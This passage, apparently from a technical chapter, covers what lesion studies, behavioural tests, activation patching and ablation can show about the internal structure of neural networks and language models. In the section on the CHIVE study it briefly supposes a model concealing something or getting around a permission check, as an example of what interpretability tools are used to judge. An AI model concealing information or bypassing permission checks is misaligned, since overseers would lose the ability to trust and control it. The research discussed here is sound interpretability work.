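But researchers publish unusual cases rather than picking patients at random. At the same rates, a clinic that examined 1,000 such patients would almost certainly see the common pattern and would have about a 7 per cent chance of seeing the rare one. That figure is rough because it depends on a single case, but it is about 50,000 times the chance for a random pair. The number of cases researchers searched can therefore matter more than how striking the best two look.

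### What happens in larger networks

In 1995, Bullinaria and Chater found instead that sufficiently large networks without separate components produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria describes and extends this work.

Bullinaria and Chater argue that regular words survive damage better because they reinforce each other during training. Training on "dint" changes the weights in a way that also helps with "tint", while training on "pint" makes "tint" worse. The network therefore learns regular words quickly, and its outputs for them end up well clear of the point at which an answer becomes wrong. Irregular words get less support and end up closer to that point, so they fail first when damage weakens the signals. Bullinaria and Chater found that irregular words failed first whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added random noise to them.

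Small networks also produced the reverse order, but as an artifact of their size. An output depends on the sum of many positive and negative contributions, and in a small network a single contribution can be larger than the whole sum. Removing it can then change the answer completely, so one unit behaves almost like a component. In Bullinaria's example, many contributions were this large with 30 units in the middle layer, but very few were with 100. The double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew. Bullinaria recommends using tens or even hundreds of times as many middle units as the task requires.

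The network's small size may explain the result for damage to the letter connections in the 2024 study. A word has only three or four letters, so each meaning unit gets its input from three or four active letter units, and losing one connection can remove a quarter or more of that input. The meaning units have many more connections with each other. If small size was the problem, scores should have varied more after damage to the letter connections than after damage to the connections between meaning units, and Malharin and colleagues report that they did. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the same would happen in a large network.

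The earlier network was also small, with ten clean-up units, but the main result is less vulnerable to this objection because averaging over 50 lesions removes much of the effect of any single unlucky deletion. Results from individual lesions are less reliable. Plaut found that results varied enough across equally severe lesions to raise concerns about relying on single patients.

### Common words and regular words

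Bullinaria later found an exception to the rule about large networks. Networks learn regular items better than irregular ones, but they also learn common items better than rare ones. In English, irregular words such as "went" and "had" tend to be common, whereas many regular verbs are rare. Irregular verbs that people seldom use tend to drop out of the language or become regular.

A frequency effect can therefore look like an effect of regularity. In a 1993 model of the past tense, Virginia Marchman found that regular verbs were more vulnerable to damage than irregular ones, but her training set presented some irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. That difference could explain why her result seems to contradict Bullinaria and Chater. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by making the irregular items 20 times as frequent.

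Frequency can also help produce a full double dissociation. Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, light damage mostly affected the regular items and heavy damage mostly affected the irregular ones. Carefully choosing the amounts of damage, and removing units from some networks and connections from others, could even produce the strong pattern.

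The proof that one resource cannot produce this pattern still holds, because the two kinds of damage do not reduce a single quantity. But neither kind targets regular or irregular items, and the network has no separate component for either. Bullinaria argues that such a careful balance could arise naturally because irregularity and frequency are linked in real languages. It would still be a coincidence, so it better explains one surprising pair of patients than a recurring pattern.

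### Whether the inference is still worth making

Nick Chater, who worked with Bullinaria on the 1995 study, rejects any general rule for inferring separate systems from double dissociations. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), he compares a person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts with a person who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. Their allergies don't show that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because the two processes share nearly everything and differ in a few chemical details.

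In another of Chater's examples, two athletes have blisters on different parts of the hand. One can no longer throw the javelin and the other can no longer put the shot, though both events use the whole hand. This closely resembles the network for concrete and abstract words. The allergies differ because their double dissociation does reveal something separate, even if it is very small. If "component" can mean anything one could disturb alone, the inference holds in both examples, but we learn almost nothing from it about how much the two tasks share.

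Back-up strategies can also produce a double dissociation between tasks that normally use the same components. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write well on a blackboard. Someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit from a tree. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and the double dissociation arises only because they have different back-up strategies. Similarly, a damaged language model might pass one test because it could copy the answer from the text, and fail another because it had to calculate the answer.

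Van Orden, Pennington and Stone had raised a more basic objection in *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001). They argued that the method assumes the modules it is supposed to discover, and that the search for ever purer cases leads researchers to divide the mind into more and more modules. The simulations support the first point, since someone who assumed modules would have found them in networks that had none. They do not show that the human mind lacks modules.

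Following the neuropsychologist Max Coltheart, Davies defends the method by denying that it ever relied on a special rule. On this view, researchers infer separate components when these best explain all the evidence, as scientists do elsewhere. The simulations then add rival explanations that researchers have to consider, but they do not refute the method. One rival explanation needs only a single number that varies. Davies describes a network in which Kello and colleagues multiplied the input to the middle units by an adjustable factor. With a low factor, the network did better on new items than on exceptions to the rules, and with a high factor it did better on the exceptions. The usual argument against a single resource did not apply, because raising the factor did not always improve performance.

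To compare explanations, Davies uses Bayes' theorem. Let $T_2$ be the theory that there are two separate systems, $T_1$ the theory that there is one, and $DD$ the double dissociation:

$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid DD)}{P(T_1 \mid DD)} = \frac{P(DD \mid T_2)}{P(DD \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

Suppose the chance of finding a double dissociation is the clinic's 7 per cent if there is one system, and 70 per cent if there are two. Finding a double dissociation would then multiply the odds in favour of two systems by ten. If other evidence had already made one system 20 times as likely as two, one system would still be twice as likely. The 70 per cent is invented, and someone would have to damage a network with two systems to estimate it.

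Research on reading shows why the other evidence matters. Patient KT read regular words and made-up words perfectly but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB read 90 per cent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. In one theory, KT has lost a route that looks up whole words and WB has lost a route that turns letters into sounds. A rival theory has a route from spelling to sound that handles every kind of word, with help from a second route through meaning. It can also explain both patients, so researchers argue instead about people who have lost much of their knowledge of meanings but still read irregular words normally. Supporters of the rival theory reply that the route from spelling to sound had learned more in those people before they fell ill. Davies reports that Coltheart considers this reply circular.

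A single dissociation can sometimes be more informative. Bullinaria found that damage to a network with one route could reproduce KT's kind of problem but not WB's, so WB's scores alone count against that class of network. Chater makes the general point that a single dissociation is a powerful constraint if whole classes of model cannot reproduce it.

Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012) that dissociations are better evidence about the structure of the mind than brain activity is. That seems plausible, since activity in a region during a task does not show that the task needs that region. Chater also notes that two tasks may activate different regions and yet share most of their machinery. The simulations do not contradict Machery's view, because dissociations can be better evidence than brain activity and still be weak evidence.

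The absence of a double dissociation is no more conclusive than its presence, and does not show that two tasks share all their components. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically fail to reveal the modules of a modular system.

### Questions to ask about a double dissociation

The answers to these questions should affect how much weight a reader gives a claim about separate components, whether in patients or in a language model.

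1. Do the two cases show the strong pattern, and are both differences larger than chance would produce?
2. How many cases did the researchers look through? If they tried 1,000 disturbances and report two, they should test those two again on new problems.
3. Does similar damage have the same effect each time? An experimenter can remove different random parts of the same component, or repeat the experiment on a model trained from another starting point. If the deficit changes direction, it probably reflects the particular deletion.
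4. Do the tasks differ in some other way? Additions in the training data may be more common than subtractions, or easier. The experimenter can choose problems that the intact model solves equally often, but should also match the size of the numbers and the number of carries, since equal scores before the damage do not guarantee equal resistance to it.
5. What happens if the experimenter removes the whole component? Partial damage may spare a task that still uses it. If complete removal also spares the task, the task probably does not need the component, unless the model has switched to a back-up strategy.
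6. Could a system without separate components produce the same result? The best answer is an experiment on one, with the same tests and the same rule for choosing cases.

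## Deciding what outputs alone can settle

Dissociations are weak evidence about a system's components, but some facts about its internal structure can be proved from its outputs. The basic results come from the theory of simple machines, and they are the best argument for relying on behavioural evidence.

### Telling two states apart from outside

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, imagined an experimenter who can press a machine's buttons and read its outputs but cannot look inside. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a state includes everything inside the machine that could affect later outputs. Suppose two copies of the machine start in the same state, receive different inputs, and then receive the same inputs. If their outputs differ during the shared inputs, the copies must have been in different states when those inputs began,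 because the same state and the same inputs would have produced the same outputs.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this into an exact count in the late 1950s. Take a machine that accepts or rejects sequences of inputs, and call two histories $u$ and $v$ equivalent if no continuation tells them apart:

$$u \sim v \quad \text{if, for every continuation } w, \text{ the machine accepts } uw \text{ exactly when it accepts } vw$$

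The smallest machine with that behaviour has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. This machine is unique, apart from the names of its states.

For example, suppose a box keeps track of a lamp that starts off. Each press of a button switches the lamp on or off, and the box reports "on" or "off" when asked. The report is "on" after one press and "off" after two, so one press and two presses must leave the box in different states. One press and three presses can leave it in the same state, because the reports will match however many more presses follow. The box therefore needs only two states, one for odd numbers of presses and one for even numbers.

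The outputs fix which distinction the box has to keep, but they leave open how it keeps it. Any of these designs would work:

- a single bit (a 0 or a 1) that flips at every press
- a counter that stores the number of presses, which the box checks for oddness when someone asks
- a tape that records every press, which the box reads from the beginning each time
- two bits, of which one flips at random at each press, with the report "on" whenever they differ

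After the first press, neither bit in the two-bit design carries any information about the lamp on its own. An engineer who opened the box and read only one of them might conclude that the box no longer stored the lamp's state. Yet all four designs give the same answers to any sequence of presses and questions.

A transformer resembles the tape because its key-value cache has entries for every earlier token. Two different texts will nearly always leave it in different states, regardless of what it has computed from them. If changing 19 to 29 in the library question changes the total the model writes, the model must have kept some trace of the difference, but storing the question is enough to do that. So outputs can establish dependence and recoverability, the two weakest of the five claims, without showing that a 42 exists at any layer before the model writes it.

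Moore also proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine unless the experimenter already knows something about it, such as a limit on its number of states. For example, a box that jams at the thousandth press looks the same as a working one in any shorter test. An experiment can also destroy the information it is meant to find, since each input moves the machine to a new state. This problem largely disappears with language models, because an experimenter can restart them from the same text as often as necessary.

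### Whether a route-finder has a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large application of these ideas to generative models. Earlier studies had often checked only whether a model's next token was legal. The researchers showed how weak this test is with a version of Connect 4 that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two positions may differ only in which moves become illegal hundreds of turns later, so a useful test has to look at longer continuations.

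"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two tests. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest continuations that are valid after the first but not the second. Its recall score is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after the first but not the second.

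In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one transformer on shortest routes, one on routes that would be shortest if the street lengths were slightly different, and one on random wandering. For new trips, 96 to 99 per cent of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 per cent of the time.

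The table gives further test results as percentages. For the last column, the researchers replaced about a tenth of the model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Routes valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
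| Shortest, altered lengths | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 3 |
| Random wandering | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A failure of compression means that the model allows different turns after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. By Moore's argument, the two routes have left the model in different states, and the difference affects its output. Its turns must therefore depend on something besides the current intersection and the destination. The trained probe could not have shown this, since it identified the right intersection at least 91 per cent of the time in every model.

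It is less clear that the models have no map. A model with an accurate map could also fail the compression test if something else, such as a habit of repeating recent turns, influenced its outputs. Vafa and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this idea, that the model has an accurate map but makes occasional random errors. They reconstructed a street map from the routes of the model trained on random wandering, and the map needed flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. This comparison does not rule out an accurate map combined with a systematic habit.

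The two models trained on shortest routes were also at a disadvantage. The tests treat any turn with a probability below 1 per cent as one the model does not allow, and training only on shortest routes would be expected to give legal but roundabout turns a low probability. The model trained on random wandering is a fairer test case. It passed the distinction test, failed the compression test for half the states, and still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when random turns replaced half of its own. With only three models it is hard to be sure, but failing to tell different places apart seems to do more harm than failing to recognise that two routes lead to the same place.

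### What a model carries over to a new task

Some of the same researchers later tested how a model learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) start with many small datasets whose labels depend only on the true state of some system. They train a copy of the model a little further on each dataset (fine-tuning) and look at how it labels new inputs. If the model has learned the system's states, it should tend to give two inputs the same label when they share a state and different labels when they do not.

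They applied this to a transformer with 109 million parameters that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The model did poorly on the new tasks. They fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of which resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true state.

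Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict the current board, and the predicted boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. On other new tasks, the models treated boards with the same legal moves more alike than boards with different ones. Boards that share the same legal moves now can still allow different moves later, so a model that predicted whole games perfectly would have to distinguish them somehow. The models tested apparently did not make full use of that distinction when learning new tasks.

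An advantage of this method is that it does not depend on how a model encodes a state. A trained probe can give different results depending on whether an Othello board is described as black and white or as "mine" and "yours", but both descriptions distinguish the same boards. For the same reason, the method cannot show which encoding a model uses. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the results reflect what the network learns easily, which may differ from what it computes when predicting an orbit.

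Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with planets to how the earlier study turned positions into tokens. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins whose vectors were unrelated at the start of training, and the model never accurately learned which bins were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and probed their activations. In a model given the last 100 positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. In a model given only the last two positions, $R^2$ was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

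Giving the models more positions made their forecasts more accurate, but accuracy alone would not have revealed that one model favoured Kepler's geometry and the other Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues had to examine the activations to find that difference, and this showed only that the quantities could be read from the activations, not that the predictions depended on those quantities.

### What competence implies

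The two taxi models trained on shortest routes failed when the task changed slightly. In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the argument runs in the other direction, from success on enough varied tasks to knowledge of the environment. They consider an agent whose policy is a rule that picks an action from the history so far and a goal. A goal may have several steps, and the number of steps is its depth. The agent must satisfy

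$$P(\text{success}) \ge (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

for every goal up to depth $n$, where $\delta$ is the largest shortfall allowed. Write $p$ for the probability that a particular action, taken in one state, leads to a particular next state. The theorem is that anyone who knows the policy can work out an estimate $\hat p$ with

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

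If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of depth 51, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. The same bound holds for an agent that is guaranteed only half the best possible success rate, but on goals of depth 101.

The proof requires an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent must see the full state and act without randomness. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to settings where some of these conditions don't hold.

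The experimenter gets the estimate from the agent's choices and never asks it for a probability. Suppose a sticky button works 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two goals for ten presses: that the button works at most $r$ times, or more than $r$ times. A perfect agent pursues whichever is more likely. At $r = 6$, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so the agent pursues that. At $r = 7$, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7.

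The same method works for the library. One can ask a model whether the shelves held more than 40 books, more than 41, more than 42, and so on. If it first answers no at 42, its answers imply a total of 42, even if the model never writes that number.

Richens and colleagues also proved that this fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can perform perfectly and still reveal nothing about the probabilities, much as the random Connect 4 player can make legal moves with no information about the board. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method still worked fairly well for agents that broke the assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent did well on average.

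In this theorem, an agent contains a world model if its policy determines one. An enormous lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem too. The table would have no entry for 0.7, but an experimenter could still recover 0.7 by asking it the eleven questions from $r = 0$ to $r = 10$. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses the model, for example to plan. The theorem is therefore about what an experimenter can recover from a system's behaviour, and the experimenter cannot use it to locate anything inside the system.

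### Identical outputs from different networks

Lookup tables are an extreme case, but ordinary neural networks can also behave identically and differ inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input. Each neuron's activation across all positions also forms a picture, so the internal differences are easy to see.

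One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other had the same layout but started with random weights and was trained to copy the skull. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the mouth and eyes. In the trained copy, most neurons showed irregular patches, and the symmetry appeared only in the final output.

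Changing single weights revealed the difference. In the network from Picbreeder, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the copy, such changes distorted the picture and nearly always broke its symmetry. The copy still looked disorganised when Kumar and colleagues tried combinations of neurons instead of single ones, and when they made changes in random directions, which do not depend on how one describes the neurons.

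No experiment that only changes the inputs could tell these networks apart, because they give the same output for every input. Fine-tuning might, since it changes the weights, and Kumar and colleagues expect disorganised networks to learn new things less easily. The networks are tiny, and the researchers present the skull only as an analogy for larger models, so the example does not show that language models are disorganised inside. But it means that even complete behavioural evidence can leave questions about structure open, and behavioural evidence about a language model is never complete.

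### Why the search might still begin with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, see a different danger in researchers looking inside a model before they know what they are looking for. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on the situation. A probe trained on true and false sentences would probably pick up both, so to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the model does.

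They borrow an argument that John Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience in 2017. Someone who studied a single ostrich feather would never discover flight, or how feathers contribute to it. Researchers studying electric fish had been applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much narrower signals, and used those to find a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

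This is a good argument for studying behaviour first. With the library sum, it makes sense to find out which edits bring the 42 back before searching for a component that restores it. The argument is much less convincing as a case for replacing internal evidence with behaviour, since the two skull networks would behave alike in every situation. Friedman and Duede do not make that case. They accept that work on mechanisms has value, and their main questions, such as when to trust or deploy a model, are largely about behaviour. Their criticism is also stronger against probes than against interventions on activations, which have limits too but can be repeated in many contexts.

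### Predicting the effect of an edit

If the question is how a model will behave, looking inside may not help. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behaviour and tries to explain it by editing prompts:

1. A language model, the target, answers each of a set of prompts 30 times.
2. Another model reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour.
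3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma made a coding error, apparently because two parameters had misleading names. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which one can check by running the prompt with the new names.

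The researchers then gave other agents the original transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also make five calls to one of three tools that read the target's activations. The tools included a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and a tool that describes activations in plain language. Agents with any of the three tools predicted no better than agents that had read only the transcript. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three model families.

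The tools helped in some cases. For the coding error, one tool's output described Gemma as probably generating a random number between "min" and "max", which helped the agent trace the error to the parameter names. In other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but it hardly ever stated that one caused the other.

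Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Most of the behaviours were simple, and anyone who can sample from a model can test an edit's effect directly. Researchers more often use these tools where they can't check the answer this way, for instance to judge whether a model knew it was concealing something. But such judgements often imply a prediction. If a model "viewed" getting around a permission check as legitimate, that is only reassuring if it would have respected the check had it seen getting around it as illegitimate. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are suggestive at best, and that researchers should ideally test them by changing the prompt or the activations.

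The study provides little evidence about internal structure, because every correct answer in it was the measured effect of a prompt edit. If two target models responded identically to every edit, as the skull networks do to every pixel position, they would have the same correct answers. A tool that revealed exactly how the two differed inside would score no higher for doing so. An agent could also predict the effect of every edit correctly from the transcript without knowing how the target produces its answers. A test of structure would need questions about what happens when an experimenter changes an activation but not the text.

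## Intervening on activations

Changing an activation without changing the text requires a copy of the network and software that can overwrite a vector partway through a run. This excludes models that companies offer only as an online service. But intervening on activations can test claims that deleting text cannot settle, especially whether the output depends on a particular internal state.

### Copying one activation between two runs

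Activation patching, which Merin used to find where an answer depended on a country, needs two prompts that differ in one respect. For the library, both prompts can contain the question, the remark "Then the library lends out 15." and the words "At first the shelves held". In the clean prompt the second shelf holds 19 books, so the next number should be 42. In the corrupted prompt it holds 29, so the next number should be 52. The procedure has four steps:

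1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its activations and record the output.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored one from the same layer and position, such as the residual stream after layer 14 at the full stop. Everything later in the network is computed from the replacement as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the clean run.

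The usual measure of the output is a logit difference. Logits are the scores that the unembedding gives to tokens, so here the difference is the score of 42 minus the score of 52. The recovery is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the recovery is

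$$\frac{2.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{3.5}{5.0} = 0.7$$

In the corrupted run, the model assigns 52 about 2.7 times the probability it assigns 42. Patching one vector reverses the order, making 42 about 12 times as likely as 52.

The same information may pass through layers 13 and 14 at the full stop, in which case patching either layer could give 0.7. The 0.7 therefore does not measure the share of the calculation that happens at that position.

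This result supports the fourth of the five claims, use, because the output depends on the state at that address, at least for these prompts. It is weaker evidence for the third claim, that the state carries the total. Copying the vector transfers everything that differs between the two runs at that address, which might be the 19 rather than the 42, and later layers could add the 19 to the 23. A third prompt, with 25 and 17 books on the shelves, helps to distinguish these cases because its total is also 42. If the experimenter copies its vector into the corrupted run and the model takes only the second number from the full stop, the model will add 17 to 23 and write 40. If the model writes 42, the vector carries either the total or both numbers. None of this tests separateness, since the experimenter has not checked whether any other task survives the change.

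Controls like this can completely change the interpretation of a result. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads did much more damage to sums with clock times than to other kinds of problem. Restoring the leading head's original activations across the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. On their own, these results could suggest that this head signals which operation to perform.

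Quirke then copied the head's activations from a problem that called for addition into one that called for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the same measure rose by 1.338 in a control where both problems called for the same operation. The patch had apparently moved general context between prompts rather than an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full set of controls on about 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type and found no clean transfer of an operation, though other components might still carry one.

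### Patching in the other direction

The experimenter can also copy a corrupted activation into the clean run and measure how much worse the output gets. Researchers call this noising, and they call the version described above denoising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two can give very different results for the same component.

The main example is the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should write "John". In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, heads known as name movers copy the right name to the output. For one name mover, denoising raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head, but noising lowered it by only 0.29. Noising probably had a small effect because other heads also favour the right name in a clean run,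 so the model can do without this one.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two effects is an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. Let $Y_{\text{noised}}$ and $Y_{\text{denoised}}$ be the outputs of the two patched runs. Then

$$\text{interaction} = (Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{noised}}) - (Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}})$$

If noising the full stop in the library example lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 3.0, the interaction is 1.0 − 3.5, or −2.5. The state at the full stop can supply most of the preference for 42 when nothing else does, but the model's output relies little on it when the rest of the run is clean.

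Other heads show the opposite pattern. Noising reveals the heads that detect a repeated name, but denoising them alone has almost no effect because they work through later heads that also need clean input. An experimenter who patches in only one direction may therefore miss part of the mechanism.

Patching results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. When they used prompts with three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51. Patching can detect only the parts of a network that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The library prompts with 19 and 29 both call for addition, so patching between them cannot show what makes the model add.

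### What to put in place of a component

Component ablation needs no second prompt, but the experimenter still has to replace the component's output with something. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the main options and propose a new one, optimal ablation. They distinguish two kinds of damage. A replacement deletes the information the component supplied, and it may also give later layers false information, which they call spoofing. For instance, if an experimenter replaces the output of a head that carries the 19 with its output from another prompt, later layers may compute as if the second shelf held 29 books.

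Optimal ablation is meant to minimise spoofing. It uses the constant that does the least damage on average over the task, found by numerical search. The other replacements in the table do not depend on the prompt either, so they do at least as much damage on average, and any extra damage must come from spoofing. The last column shows how small the damage from optimal ablation was by comparison, for the median component of GPT-2 small on the task with names.

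| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 33.0% |
| Resampled | Its output on another prompt, picked at random | 17.7% |
| Optimal | The constant that does least damage | 100% |

For a typical component, then, most of the damage that the older methods measure does not come from losing information. But optimal ablation, like mean ablation, needs a varied set of prompts. If the shelves held 42 books in every prompt, the best constant could encode 42, and a component that calculates the total would appear unnecessary.

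The choice of ablation method can reverse a conclusion. A small experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested which attention head in layer 12 drives a feature that responds to repeated words. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's activation by 57 per cent, which suggests that the head drives the feature, but replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7 per cent, which suggests that it does not. Setting the output to zero may be less reliable here, because a head rarely outputs exactly zero in normal use and later layers may react to it unpredictably. A result from one kind of ablation is worth checking with another.

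### When later parts make up for the loss

Even with a good replacement, ablation can understate what a component does, because later parts of the network may compensate. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who identified the attention heads that perform the task with names, found that other heads took over when they removed the name movers. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found compensation when they removed whole layers from a model completing factual statements, and called it the Hydra effect. In one mechanism they identified, feedforward layers normally erase part of what earlier layers have written, so they erase less when an earlier layer is gone. *GIM* (2025) describes attention heads that similarly suppress an earlier signal less once its source has been ablated.

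Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text by removing one head at a time. They started from a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the score of the correct next token. Without self-repair, removing the head should lower the score by that amount. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

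Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many later-layer heads in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation.

They also identified a mechanism that involves no other head or layer. Before the unembedding, the network divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its overall size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes, the score of the correct token changes by

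$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, then the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in size offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from small sets of neurons that erase earlier outputs, and these sets vary between prompts. Self-repair therefore does not prove that a network has components dedicated to replacing others.

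### Removing the main head and its backup together

Some heads behave like backups, and testing one component at a time can miss them. The table gives invented figures for how much ablating a main head and its backup reduces the logit difference.

| Removed | Cost |
|---|---|
| Main head | 0.5 |
| Backup | 0 |
| Both | 3.0 |

Removing both heads has an effect of 3.0, although the first two rows suggest that it should be 0.5, with the main head mattering a little and the backup not at all. Once the main head is gone, removing the backup adds another 2.5. GPT-2 small shows a similar pattern in the task with names. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.22, from 2.53. When the backups were also disabled, the drop was 1.76.

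Gong and colleagues published a method for finding such backups in July 2026:

1. Remove each candidate head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main heads.
3. With the main heads still removed, remove each candidate again and measure the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

In the invented example, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 2.5. (The actual method measures changes in the whole distribution over next tokens rather than in one logit difference.)

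One test of the new method used the eight backup heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had documented in GPT-2 small. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored 0.33, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The new method scored 0.91, and the best of the other methods in the main test scored 0.82.

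That comparison favours the new method, because Gong and colleagues supplied it with the main heads but did not supply them to the best rival. A different rival that did have them scored only 0.63. But the new method's score fell to 0.60 when it also had to find the main heads, so it is better suited to completing a known mechanism than to finding one from scratch. With only eight backups to find, its lead of 0.09 over the best rival could also be due to chance.

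Gong and colleagues tested whether the selected heads carry out the repair, since a ranking that agrees with earlier labels does not show this. They removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. This is good evidence that the selected heads' response matters.

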